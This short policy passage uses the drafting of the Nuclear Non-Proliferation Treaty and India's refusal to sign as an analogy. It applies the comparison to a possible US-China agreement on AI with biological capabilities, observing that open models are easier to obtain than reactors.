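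The NPT shows how a small group can draft a treaty and a larger one can improve it. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in August 1967 after negotiating mostly with each other. Countries without nuclear weapons then insisted on additions, including an article on disarmament and firmer promises about peaceful technology, and most of them joined. India still thought the bargain was unfair, refused to sign, and tested a nuclear device in 1974. A country that rejected an American and Chinese bargain on biological AI could act outside it by downloading an open model, whereas India needed a reactor.
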